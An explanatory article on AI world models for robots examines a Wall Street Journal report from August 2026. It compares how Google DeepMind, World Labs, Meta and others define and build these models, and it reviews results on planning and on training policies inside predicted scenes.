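# World models for robots: the Wall Street Journal's August 2026 report and the evidence behind it

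## What did the Wall Street Journal report?

A world model is an AI model that predicts how a scene will change, usually in response to an action, such as where a cup will slide if a gripper pushes it or what a driver will see after turning the wheel. Developers use world models to generate playable video games, to give other AI systems a place to practise, and to control robots. Developers do not agree on a definition. The Associated Press report *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, calling the term "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today".

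In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published "AI's Next Big Leap Is Into the Real World", by its technology columnist Christopher Mims. According to the sentence under the headline, engineers and investors are rushing into world models, also called large action models, hoping to revolutionize robotics as ChatGPT revolutionized writing and programming. *הקפיצה הגדולה הבאה של הבינה המלאכותית היא אל העולם האמיתי* (2026), the Hebrew version published by the Israeli business newspaper Globes, preserves that sentence.

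The original article was online by August 23 at the latest. The Greek version, Reporter.gr's *WSJ* (2026), is stamped 20:55 that Sunday, which is early afternoon in New York. Globes published its version at 19:10 Israel time on August 24, and bioethics.com, a website that collects news on bioethics, carried an extract the same day. The article was short, at about 1,075 words in Hebrew. We could not establish which companies, funding rounds or test results Mims named in it, so the companies described below come from other reporting and only illustrate the claims.

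### The claims

Mims started from the idea that physical work needs a different kind of model from the language models behind chatbots. Developers train language models mainly to predict text. Whether a chatbot is writing a sonnet or computer code, its model computes from the text so far which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next, adds it and repeats the calculation.

Science Friday, an American radio programme, had already covered this argument on August 19. It reported that experts doubt next-word prediction will serve a warehouse robot, which has to keep track of the objects around it and avoid bumping into them. O'Brien quotes Li's version, that language models learn the statistics of text while world models learn the statistics of space and time, including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. Li's argument has some merit. People rarely write down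 how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato, for example, so a model trained only on text has little information about it.

"A different kind of model" is a loose description, though. World models work with the physical world "instead of or in addition to" language, according to Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026), and those used for robots can do both. A robot's policy is the software that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next action. Many recent policies began as models trained on pictures and text, which developers then adapted to output movements. According to a post on the developer blog of NVIDIA, which makes the chips that much of the industry uses, this earlier training helped, but such policies have hit a "language-to-action grounding wall" because they still have to learn from robot data how words and pixels translate into behaviour. The post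 favours starting from a model trained on video, which already represents how scenes move. That model also takes instructions in words, so the disagreement is not over whether to use language but over what a model should learn to predict before it is adapted to control a robot.

The phrase "also called large action models" is even less precise, because *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists action models and world models as separate lines of work.

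According to Mims, the new models learn from video games and simulations. A simulation is a program that computes what would happen in some setting. A virtual robot in a simulation can drop a plate ten thousand times without breaking a real one. Training a model means giving it examples, or letting it try things, and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that its output comes closer to what the developers want. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specific set of data, such as recordings from the one type of robot arm that a factory owns.

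"Trained on video games" can describe two different procedures. A developer can collect recordings of people playing and train a model to predict the next image or button press, or let the model play the game itself. Recordings capture human skill, but they contain only what players happened to do. Playing the game allows the model any number of attempts, but somebody has to define success, and the model plays very badly at first.

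The company General Intuition uses recorded clips from Medal, a service on which gamers share footage of their play. Sacra's *Selling Pretrained Intent Models*, a business analysis of the company, explains that these clips are attractive because they include the buttons the player pressed. If a car swerves in a Medal clip, the data also includes the command that caused the swerve, which an ordinary internet video lacks. Sacra calls this combination "a record of intent, action, and consequence" and considers it much closer to the data that a robot needs.

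Sacra also describes how a robotics team could use the result. The team would do most of the training in a simulator that is itself a trained model, fine-tune the policy on a small amount of real-world data, and then run it on its own hardware. Even in this sympathetic account of the business, training requires real-world recordings as well as games and simulations, and the amount a given robot needs greatly affects the cost.

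Mims's strongest claim was that the models can now, in some circumstances, move through three-dimensional space and handle objects on the basis of simple instructions. The instructions are the new part. A conventional factory robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed, and each new task requires new programming. A robot that can act on "put the cup on the shelf" needs a policy that finds the cup and the shelf in its camera image, works out a movement and corrects it along the way, even for cups and shelves it may not have seen before.

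The strength of the claim depends on what "in some circumstances" means, which could be anything from one well-rehearsed tabletop to most of the kitchens in a city. The claim also combines moving through a room with handling objects. These differ a good deal in difficulty, and a robot that does one well may do the other badly. Moving through a room mostly requires avoiding contact, whereas handling objects requires making it, and friction, weight and soft materials all affect the result. Checking the claim would require a list of the tasks, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

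Nobody was controlling the robot remotely. That practice, called teleoperation, is sometimes used to get a job done and often to record examples for training. It is a standard but slow source of robot data. *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot*, an issue of the newsletter topicqueue, lists an open design for a two-armed teleoperation rig that costs about $14,000 and a cheaper way to record demonstrations, a handheld gripper for about €490. Even with cheaper hardware, somebody still has to perform every demonstration, whereas gamers produce enormous quantities of recordings for fun. That difference in supply largely explains why anyone would try to teach a robot with video games.

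Mims's claim that money and engineers are flowing into world models is the easiest of his claims to confirm. O'Brien reports that Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models at Brown University when he quit to found Overworld, a world-model company. Castricato thinks fundamental research on language models is basically over and only applications remain. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. In July 2026, Ars Technica counted world models among the kinds of AI drawing high expectations and massive funding rounds. Two months earlier, Goldman (2026) had put the investment in the billions in the headline *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*.

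These people have their own reasons to be enthusiastic. Castricato has a company to promote, and many researchers who work on language models would dispute his verdict on their field. Fraenkel (2026), in *AI mastered language. The physical world is next*, argued in March that the next great leap in AI would come from machines that understand the physical world. Mims's headline made nearly the same claim five months later. Fraenkel is a partner at Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in General Intuition. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that the flow of money is evidence of what investors expect and only weak evidence of what robots can do. LeCun, who has as much at stake in the idea as anyone, says that "world model" is "quickly becoming a buzzword". He uses the term narrowly, to mean something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences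 of its actions.

### The column of September 2025

Mims had written about world models eleven months earlier. The technology news site Slashdot quotes that column at length in its summary, *Researchers (Including Google) are Betting on Virtual 'World Models' for Better AI*. The column's theme was that AI systems were "book smart" and now had to become "street smart" by practising in simulations, much as a person might learn to drive by playing the racing game *Gran Turismo* or to fly with *Microsoft Flight Simulator*.

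The main example was Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates a realistic landscape from a written description and lets a user or another AI system move around in it. At the time it was a research preview, not open to the public. An AI system could learn in these landscapes through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Jack Parker-Holder, one of the project's leaders, told the Journal that Genie 3 was part of a system that could help train the AI that someday pilots robots and self-driving cars. Developers could also fill the landscapes with people to teach the AI system how to behave around them.

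Some of Slashdot's readers were unconvinced. One asked why anyone would bother when there is already a real world to learn from. Cost and safety are fairly good reasons, since a robot that learns by trial and error in a real kitchen breaks things. Another reader accepted simulated worlds in principle but objected to ones generated by an AI system, which is a stronger objection. Engineers who write a simulator by hand use equations of motion that others can check, whereas a generated world depends on a trained model's predictions. Where those predictions are wrong, a policy trained in that world will learn the errors too. A third reader complained that nearly all the videos on Google's page for Genie 3 lasted only a couple of seconds. Anonymous comments prove nothing about the technology, but predictions that stay accurate for only a couple of seconds would be of limited use for tasks that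 take minutes.

By August 2026 the claim had changed in two ways. In the 2025 column, AI would "someday" pilot robots, but in the 2026 column the models can already move about and handle objects in some circumstances. The world model's role had also changed. In the earlier column, it was a simulated environment for training the policy, which was a separate piece of software. In the later one, the models themselves do the moving and handling, which helps explain how "large action model" could come to be used as another name for a world model. Nobody would have called Genie 3 an action model, because it produces virtual environments.

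The ambition was also more modest in 2026. The 2025 column reported an almost unanimous belief among AI pioneers that world models are crucial to the next generation of AI, and said many thought them critical to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is better than people in every area. Mims cautioned that it was unclear whether the bets would lead to the superintelligence that company leaders predicted, and that AI with better spatial reasoning was a nearer prospect. The comparison in 2026 is with ChatGPT, a product that people use every day. That is a lower bar than general intelligence and much easier to check, since the test is whether a wide range of people and businesses find such robots useful.

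World Labs made a similar move towards robots over the same months. The 2025 column described it as a start-up for which Li had raised $230 million. By the summer of 2026, topicqueue reported, it had entered robotics by acquiring a company called SceniX.

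## What is a world model, and is it the same as a large action model?

World models and large action models are different. A world model predicts what will happen after an action, and a large action model chooses the action, although some recent robot systems do both. The Journal's "also called" treats the terms as synonyms. The difference is easiest to see when both models are written as formulas.

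### The formal definitions

Researchers usually write a world model as

p(s' | s, a)

Here s is the state of the world at one moment, a is an action, and s' (pronounced "s prime") is the state a moment later. The p stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. It has to be a probability because the same push on the same mug can have different results.

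"State" has a strict meaning. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by Fei-Fei Li and the company's team, defines it as a complete description of the world at a given moment, down to the position and velocity of every object. No robot ever has that. Its camera supplies an observation, o, which is only a partial view: a picture of a mug shows the near side and perhaps not how much tea is in it. The formula for a policy starts from this partial view:

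π(a | o, l)

The Greek letter π (pi) is the usual symbol for a policy, and l is the instruction in ordinary language. The expression gives the probability that the robot takes each possible action, given its sensor readings and the instruction.

Suppose a mug of tea stands on a kitchen table and someone tells a robot to move it to a tray. For the action "slide the mug across", a world model might predict a 70% chance that the mug arrives upright and a 30% chance that it tips over. For "lift it by the handle", the figures might be 95% and 5%. These predictions would be the same if the robot had been told to leave the mug alone and fetch a plate, because the world model doesn't receive the instruction. The policy receives the camera image and the instruction and returns a movement, such as closing the gripper around the handle, but no prediction of where the mug will end up. If the instruction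 changes to fetching the plate, the movement should change too.

A developer can turn a world model into a policy by adding a score, R, for how well each outcome fits the instruction. A program then plans by trying candidate actions in the model and picking the one with the highest expected score, the sum of p(s' | s, a) × R(s', l) over all possible next states. If an upright mug on the tray scores 1 and anything else scores 0, lifting has an expected score of 0.95 and sliding 0.70, so the program picks lifting. In *World Models*, the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) calls planning "System 2" and contrasts it with "System 1", which maps a state straight to an action without predicting the result. He puts agents based on language models in System 1.

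*General agents need world models*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. Roughly, if an agent keeps choosing well between different goals, its choices reveal which outcomes are likely. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which a kitchen robot does not. It also covers only agents with a wide range of goals, so a policy that only moves one mug to one tray could work without such a model.

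Some researchers make a similar point about language models. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, Angjoo Kanazawa of the University of California, Berkeley, says they already have "a very good world model", though nobody really understands how it works. But a world model inside a policy or a chatbot is much less convenient than a separate one, because an engineer can't simply give it a state and an action and read off the result.

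### Where the term comes from

Goldman traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Turing Post's *Topic 35* describes the three parts of their system, which played a car-racing game and a simple first-person shooter. The vision part compressed each image into a short list of numbers. The memory part predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action. The controller used the current list and the memory part's internal state to select an action.

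These parts match the formulas closely. The memory is p(s' | s, a), with the compressed image used as the state. The controller is a policy that needs no instruction, since each game had a single goal. It was a tiny linear function, which Ha and Schmidhuber tuned with an evolutionary method, trying many variants and building on the ones that scored best. Most of the learning went into describing and predicting the game. Ha told Goldman that such systems let an AI train inside "hallucinated dreams" before it acts in the real world. The paper behind much of the current work had a world model and an action model as separate components.

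The idea is much older. World Labs traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, and LeCun traces it to a 1962 method in optimal control, the mathematics of steering machines. In lecture slides for a Stanford course, Gu (2026) quotes the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik, who is "not a particular fan" of the term "world model". Malik says that control theorists had used "dynamics model" since 1960, and that the change of name left people unsure which definition they were discussing. Gu defines a world model as the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns to predict its environment. One example is DreamerV3, an agent described in *Nature* in April 2025, which improves its behaviour by imagining future scenarios.

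### Testing the Journal's synonym

General Intuition, which trains on gamers' clips from Medal, works on both kinds of model and distinguishes between them. World models predict how an environment evolves given actions, whereas action models "do the opposite" and generate actions given observations, according to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*. Chief executive Pim de Witte told GamesBeat that the company's models predict the actions people take in games, not the pixels. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *General Intuition*, says the world models "provide training environments" for the company's agents. In the kitchen example, the world model would replace the kitchen and the action model would control the robot practising in it.

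"Opposite" is a little loose. The true reverse of a world model is an inverse dynamics model, which takes the states before and after and infers the action between them, p(a | s, s'). It could infer that somebody had slid the mug, but not whether sliding it was a good idea. A policy must choose an action from only the "before" state and the instruction.

Vinod Khosla, whose firm led General Intuition's latest funding round, lists world models among the things AI already has and calls large action models "the next big leap". This is an investor's slogan, but it suggests that even people promoting large action models don't treat the two terms as synonyms.

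The synonym comes closest to being right for world action models, or WAMs. Fox, in *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, presents them as a new way to build general-purpose robot policies, starting from a video model. NVIDIA's DreamZero is one. A single network outputs both a forecast of the scene and the robot's next movement, so in symbols it represents p(s', a | o, l), the probability of an action and an outcome together. By the ordinary rules of probability,

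p(s', a | o, l) = π(a | o, l) × p(s' | o, a, l)

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second is a world model that starts from an observation instead of the full state. Both "large action model" and "world model" are therefore correct names for such a system. But choosing actions and predicting their results are separate abilities, and the system may be better at one than the other. For example, its forecast could show the mug rising off the table while the real gripper misses it.

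In other cases, treating the terms as synonyms is misleading. A policy adapted from a model of images and text, known as a vision-language-action model or VLA, outputs actions but doesn't have to predict anything. Genie 3, the Google DeepMind system from Mims's earlier column, makes predictions but doesn't choose actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) write in *Genie 3* that it is "not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. Its formula therefore includes the agent's action, a, but not its instruction, l. Anyone who equates the terms may wrongly infer from a lifelike generated video that a robot can act, or from a robot folding a towel that its software can predict how cloth moves.

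### What companies sell as world models

Nobody can record the full state of a kitchen, so every developer has to predict something else. Google DeepMind predicts images, World Labs builds three-dimensional scenes, and AMI Labs predicts abstract summaries.

**Video that responds to actions.** A user of Genie 3 can describe a place, move around in it, and type in events such as a change of weather or a new character. Genie 3 generates 720p video at 24 frames per second, computing each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the latest command. It has no three-dimensional map of the place, so if the user turns away from a tree and back again, the tree is still there only because the earlier frames influence the new ones. This visual memory reaches back up to a minute, or about 1,440 frames, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes before accumulated errors become a problem.

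A robot's policy could practise in such a world, or a developer could test it there. Google DeepMind tried something similar with SIMA, its agent for virtual 3D settings, which pursued assigned goals in worlds generated by Genie 3 by sending navigation commands. This is useful preparation for moving around a home but much less useful for handling objects, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that the range of actions an agent can perform directly is limited. A typed event can make a mug appear, but it doesn't give a robot practice in holding one. Genie 3 also can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy, so it is poorly suited to preparing a robot for a particular building.

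Google has since replaced it with Genie 4. In October, Google announced that the new model would have sound, "advanced physics", more natural human motion and steering by its Gemini models (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Google opened it to eligible subscribers of the Google AI Ultra plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). For robotics, the physics matters far more than the sound, especially whether objects behave properly when gripped.

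**Explorable 3D scenes.** World Labs' product Marble turns text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch into a 3D scene in two forms. One consists of Gaussian splats, a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any angle. The other is a collision mesh, a set of surfaces that a physics engine uses to work out which objects touch. Marble supplies the starting state, s, and the physics engine, a program that calculates motion from equations, predicts the next state, s', when the robot acts, so Marble alone is not a complete world model under the formal definition.

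The company's newer model does more of the job. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that works with text, images, camera positions and depth maps, which record how far away each point in an image is. It can output up to a minute of video as well as 3D scenes. World Labs filmed two large spaces with a phone, rebuilt them from 24 frames each, and sent simulated robots through them while Atlas generated the colour images that the robots' cameras would have recorded. Atlas can also produce the matching depth data. The movement here is mostly the camera's, which changes the observation but not the state of the room. For handling objects, the company makes the weaker claim that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation of how they move and interact.

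A developer could use these scenes to let a robot practise in a copy of the warehouse where it will work, with varied lighting and objects. The copy has to be accurate, and World Labs warns that generated geometry can look right but produce nonsensical physics because its scale is wrong or its surfaces pass through each other. Across seven benchmarks of 3D reconstruction, Atlas's average error was about 2.5%, against 2.9% for the best specialised model. An error of 2.5% is about five centimetres on a surface two metres from the camera. A wheeled robot driving around a table can tolerate that, but a robot putting a finger through the handle of a mug would have to correct itself as it moves.

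World Labs and Google DeepMind disagree about whether the 3D scene is necessary. World Labs classes Genie 3 as a system that "produces what a viewer would see, not what is", and puts its own earlier video model, RTFM, in the same class. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reply in effect that methods built on an explicit 3D representation need someone to provide it first, and that worlds generated frame by frame are "far more dynamic and rich". Both have a point, because a robot developer can measure a 3D scene and return to it later, but a scanned cupboard doesn't open until a person or another model adds a hinge. World Labs is also narrowing the gap. Its *Research & Insights* lists a real-time, interactive version of Atlas, called Frameboy, from November 5, a few weeks after the company announced that it was joining the chipmaker AMD.

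**Abstract features.** AMI Labs, LeCun's company, does not try to predict images at all. Its models take in sensor data and a proposed action, and they return a list of numbers that summarises the expected result. The method is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, Enc, turns the image from before the action into a list of numbers. A predictor, Pred, takes that list and the action and estimates the next list. The encoder also processes the image from after the action, and training adjusts the system so that

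Pred(Enc(o), a) ≈ Enc(o')

where o' is the later observation. Because the target is a summary, the encoder can leave out what nobody could predict, such as the exact ripples on the tea, and keep the position of the mug.

The encoder could make every prediction correct by returning the same numbers for every image, but the predictions would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and LeCun lists two families of remedies. In distillation, one network learns to match the output of another, typically a slowly changing copy of itself. The other family rewards the encoder for keeping information. SIGReg, a recent method LeCun co-developed, does this by pushing the encoder's outputs towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction.

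A robot would use such a model for planning. The developer supplies a picture of the goal, say the mug on the tray, and the encoder summarises it. A search program then runs a candidate sequence of actions through the predictor, compares the final summary with the goal's, and adjusts the actions until the two are close. LeCun would like the model to be differentiable, so that the program can calculate how a slight change in each action would alter the result instead of guessing. The search can also include guardrails, which are penalties for outcomes to avoid, such as spilled tea. LeCun's examples of this kind of planning include DINO-WM and Meta's V-JEPA 2.

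LeCun argues that generative models, which try to reproduce the data in full, do not work for images, video and other noisy signals, partly because their pixel predictions come out blurry. If a mug might roll left or right, a model trained to minimise its average error will draw a smear that covers both possibilities. But the work LeCun cites for this dates from 2016, and his claim is out of date as a judgement of picture quality. Atlas, which makes a minute of video at 1440p, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until one sharp possibility remains. LeCun's better argument is that a generative model uses computation to predict every ripple when the plan depends only on the mug. However, a model that leaves out the ripples predicts a list of numbers instead of images, so an engineer can't see from its output that the mug has gone missing, and a policy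 that takes camera images as its input can't practise on it.

### Li's definition and LeCun's

LeCun complains that "world model" is becoming a buzzword and defines it strictly, as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation. He says world models should not be world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generation systems. That rules out Genie 3, Marble and Atlas, and so most of the best-known products sold as world models. Even the 2018 system only partly fits, because it made its predictions in compressed form, as LeCun recommends, but its vision part was a variational autoencoder, which he classes as generative.

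Li complains that the term "world model" is overloaded. People use it for a video model that draws beautiful but impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly. She excludes none of these systems and sorts them by what they output. She starts from a loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the state gives rise to the next observation, on which the agent bases its next action. She calls systems that output observations renderers, those that output the state simulators, and those that output actions planners.

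Li's planners include VLAs and WAMs, so by this definition a large action model is one kind of world model. This is probably the best defence of the Journal's phrase, but it doesn't make the two terms equivalent, since Genie 3 would still not be an action model. It also stretches the term "world model" a long way, because a VLA that has only learned to copy human demonstrations may never have had to predict what an action would do. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, which Li co-founded, gives a narrower definition in which a central goal of world models is to predict the consequences of an action, including actions that were never in the training data.

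Each definition suits the company of the person proposing it. Li calls simulators the most consequential of the three categories, and World Labs describes Marble as its first move into simulation. LeCun's definition describes what AMI Labs is building and excludes most of its rivals. LeCun advises researchers to abandon generative models, while Li expects the categories to merge into one model that can render a scene, simulate it and plan actions in it. If someone builds that model, "world model" and "action model" will refer to two of its outputs.

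## How does a world model control a robot?

A robot's motors need commands, but a world model in the strict sense produces only predictions. Developers get from predictions to commands in several ways. A robot can use a world model to predict the results of many possible actions, then perform the most promising one. Developers can train a policy in predicted scenes before running it on a robot. They can also adapt a video model to output the robot's movements along with the video. Developers also test policies in predicted scenes, which doesn't move a robot but helps them choose which policy to install.

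In all of these uses, errors accumulate and predictions take time to compute. To look several seconds ahead, a world model has to treat its own predictions as observations, so a mistake in one frame carries over into the next. If each predicted frame has a 1% chance of introducing a serious mistake, such as a cup sinking into a table, the chance of getting through 100 frames (five seconds of video at 20 frames per second) without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A large video model can also easily take seconds to respond. A robot that reacts to changes around it has to respond within tens of milliseconds, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the NVIDIA paper that introduced DreamZero.

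### Planning

Suppose a robot has to push a cup 12 centimetres to the right, onto a coaster. A planning program proposes three pushes and runs each through the world model. It scores each predicted result by the cup's remaining distance from the coaster in centimetres, adding 50 if the cup tips over, so lower scores are better. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate push | Predicted result | Score |
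|---|---|---|
| Gentle | The cup slides 5 cm | 7 |
| Medium | The cup slides 10 cm | 2 |
| Hard | The cup slides 12 cm and tips over | 50 |

The program picks the medium push and the robot performs it. The camera then shows that the cup moved only 8 centimetres, perhaps because the table was sticky. The program uses this new image, with the cup 4 centimetres short, to propose another set of pushes. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Looking again after every action stops errors from accumulating, although it can't undo a push that sends the cup off the table.

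A real robot has far more than three options at each step, and even three would give 3^10, or 59,049, different plans of ten pushes. Planning programs therefore try a sample of the plans and concentrate on the promising ones.

V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta, works this way. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained it using JEPA, the method favoured by LeCun, a co-author. They first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then left the encoder unchanged and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, a common research robot, with a two-finger gripper. This video came from Droid, a public dataset of teleoperated robots, and included both successful and failed attempts. The tasks needed no labels, because the predictor only had to learn how the picture changes when the gripper moves. Each action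 is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens or closes.

With a photograph of the cup on the coaster as the goal, the score for a plan of T actions is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the encoded camera image (a list of numbers), s is the current position of the gripper, and z_goal is the encoded photograph. P is the model's prediction of the encoded image after the last action. The bars with the small 1 mean that the program subtracts one list from the other, drops any minus signs and adds up the differences to get the distance between the lists. Each list contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, about 360,000, which describe the whole picture, so nobody has to write a program that finds the cup. But a small distance doesn't guarantee that the task is done, and a survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing,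 and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that such distances can omit details that matter to the task.

To find a plan with a low score, the program draws 800 random plans from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them all, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It does this ten times, then uses the average of the final distribution as its plan. That makes 8,000 predictions before the arm moves. In the timed experiments, each plan was only one action long, and the calculation took 16 seconds on a single high-end consumer graphics processor (GPU).

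The team tested the model on Franka arms in two labs absent from the training data, making ten attempts at each task in each lab. Moving the empty gripper to a given place always worked. The table gives the average success rates for the tasks that involve an object.

| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% |
| Move the gripper while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

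These results are impressive for a model trained on so little robot data, none of it from either lab. It is a bit odd that the success rate is much higher for placing a box than for grasping one, since the robot has to grasp the box before it can place it. Each figure is based on 20 attempts, so small differences mean little.

For picking and placing, people also supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The program worked towards the first photograph for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the final one for 4. People had therefore done the long-range planning, and the model only had to find the actions that led from one photograph to the next. At 16 seconds each, the 18 actions needed to move one cup take almost five minutes of computing.

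Planning with generated video was much slower. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, NVIDIA's video model, to the same robot data and had it try a tenth as many plans. It still took four minutes per action, or more than an hour per pick-and-place attempt, and every such attempt failed. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every pixel wastes computation. However, the researchers were comparing their own method with their adaptation of a rival's early model, so the result doesn't show that video models in general are unsuitable for planning.

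V-JEPA 2-AC had two more practical weaknesses. Its predictor had to infer from the picture which way a command would move the gripper, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. It also took its instructions as photographs, which is awkward because someone who wanted the table cleared would first have to produce a picture of the cleared table.

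Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC needs only the final photograph. For *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on recordings from 12 types of robot. The recordings include 6,692 hours with matching actions, more than a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. On a real Franka arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping attempts, 50% of lifting attempts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place rates in 2025 were much higher, at 80% and 65%, but the task is much harder without the intermediate photographs.

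RoboJEPA also suggests how difficult the cup example is. In simulated kitchens, models learned to steer the gripper to a chosen position after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training. Pushing an object towards a target began to work only at about 10^22, a hundred times as many. On the real robot, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object it was holding.

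Accumulating errors turned out to matter a great deal. At first, Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict two steps ahead from their own output. On a task that required moving around an obstacle, smaller models then often beat larger ones. When the team extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, performance rose fairly steadily with the amount of computation. The prediction error L followed the curve

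L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the computation spent on training and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain however much computation one added. The models were already close to that floor, so the next improvement probably has to come from more varied recordings and not from larger models.

Planning is still slow. Even with the team's robot connected to a cluster of GPUs, a plan of several steps took several seconds. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses one cause of the delay. A normal planner predicts the result of each action in turn, while Fast-JEPA predicts the outcome of a complete sequence at once. This made planning 2.41 times as fast as with INTACT, another planning method, and achieved an average success rate of 96.5% on four benchmark tasks. A similar speedup would still leave RoboJEPA's planning time far above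 tens of milliseconds. For now, this kind of planning suits tasks in which nothing moves while the robot plans.

### Practice inside the model

A developer can do most of the computing before the robot has to act. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train a policy in scenes predicted by the world model instead of in the real world, and only the finished policy runs on the robot. Researchers often call this method "training in imagination".

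The best-known systems of this kind belong to the Dreamer series. According to Zholus and colleagues, an earlier project, DayDreamer, applied the method directly to physical robots, which learned to move around and handle objects. The newer Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, tackles a longer task, but in the video game Minecraft. The task, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is to obtain diamonds, which requires first gathering wood and stone and making a series of tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

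The agent could not play the game while it was learning. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction with robots in mind, since letting a half-trained policy loose on a real machine is often slow or dangerous. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned from the recordings to predict the next frame, in compressed form, from the earlier frames and the player's action.
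2. The researchers added a policy, which learned to copy the players on 20 tasks, and a reward model, which learned to recognise when a task was complete.
3. The policy practised. Starting from a recorded situation, it chose an action, the world model predicted the next frame, the reward model scored it, and the cycle repeated. Training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones.

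"Better than expected" requires a number to compare with. The agent learns to estimate the total future reward

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.997, so rewards count for less the further away they are. At 20 actions per second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value. With this estimate, a practice run can end long before the reward arrives, which limits the number of frames the world model has to predict in a row. A penalty also keeps the policy fairly close to the one that copied human players, so it can't drift into completely unnatural behaviour.

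The researchers then let the agent play the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. No other agent trained only on recordings had found diamonds. Practicing in the world model worked better than only copying the players, especially at the difficult later stages. But 0.7% is a low success rate for something people do in 20 minutes, and the agent followed a fixed list of intermediate tasks that the researchers had written, much as people had used photographs to divide a long job into steps for V-JEPA 2-AC.

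To test whether world models predicted the consequences of actions correctly, a person tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside each model's predicted game. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. Oasis tended to fill in large structures after a player had placed a few blocks, so a policy that practised there might learn that a few blocks are enough to build a wall. Dreamer 4 still had weaknesses, including a memory of only 9.6 seconds and inventory items that sometimes changed for no reason.

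The model was also fast, generating 21 frames per second on a single H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. It needed 4 passes through the network to remove the noise from each frame, where a standard method used 64. The policy doesn't have to practise in real time, but a faster world model gives it more attempts for the same money.

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot recordings, and people could steer the predicted arm to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This is promising for the world model, but it doesn't show that a policy trained in the model would work on a real arm. Dreamer 4's main experiments do not include a robot policy.

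More recent studies have tested practice in a world model on simulated and physical robots. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compares it with practice in the environment itself, which was a conventional simulator. A policy that practised in a world model trained without examples of the target tasks succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for one that had about 500 attempts in the simulator. When the world model was also trained on 500 recordings of those tasks, the policy's success rate rose to 66.0%, compared with 58.8% for one that had 2,500 attempts in the simulator. Practice in a world model can therefore replace many attempts in the environment, at least when that environment is a simulator. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that practice in the world model from *PlayWorld* (2026), which was trained on a robot's autonomous play,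 improved performance on physical robots.

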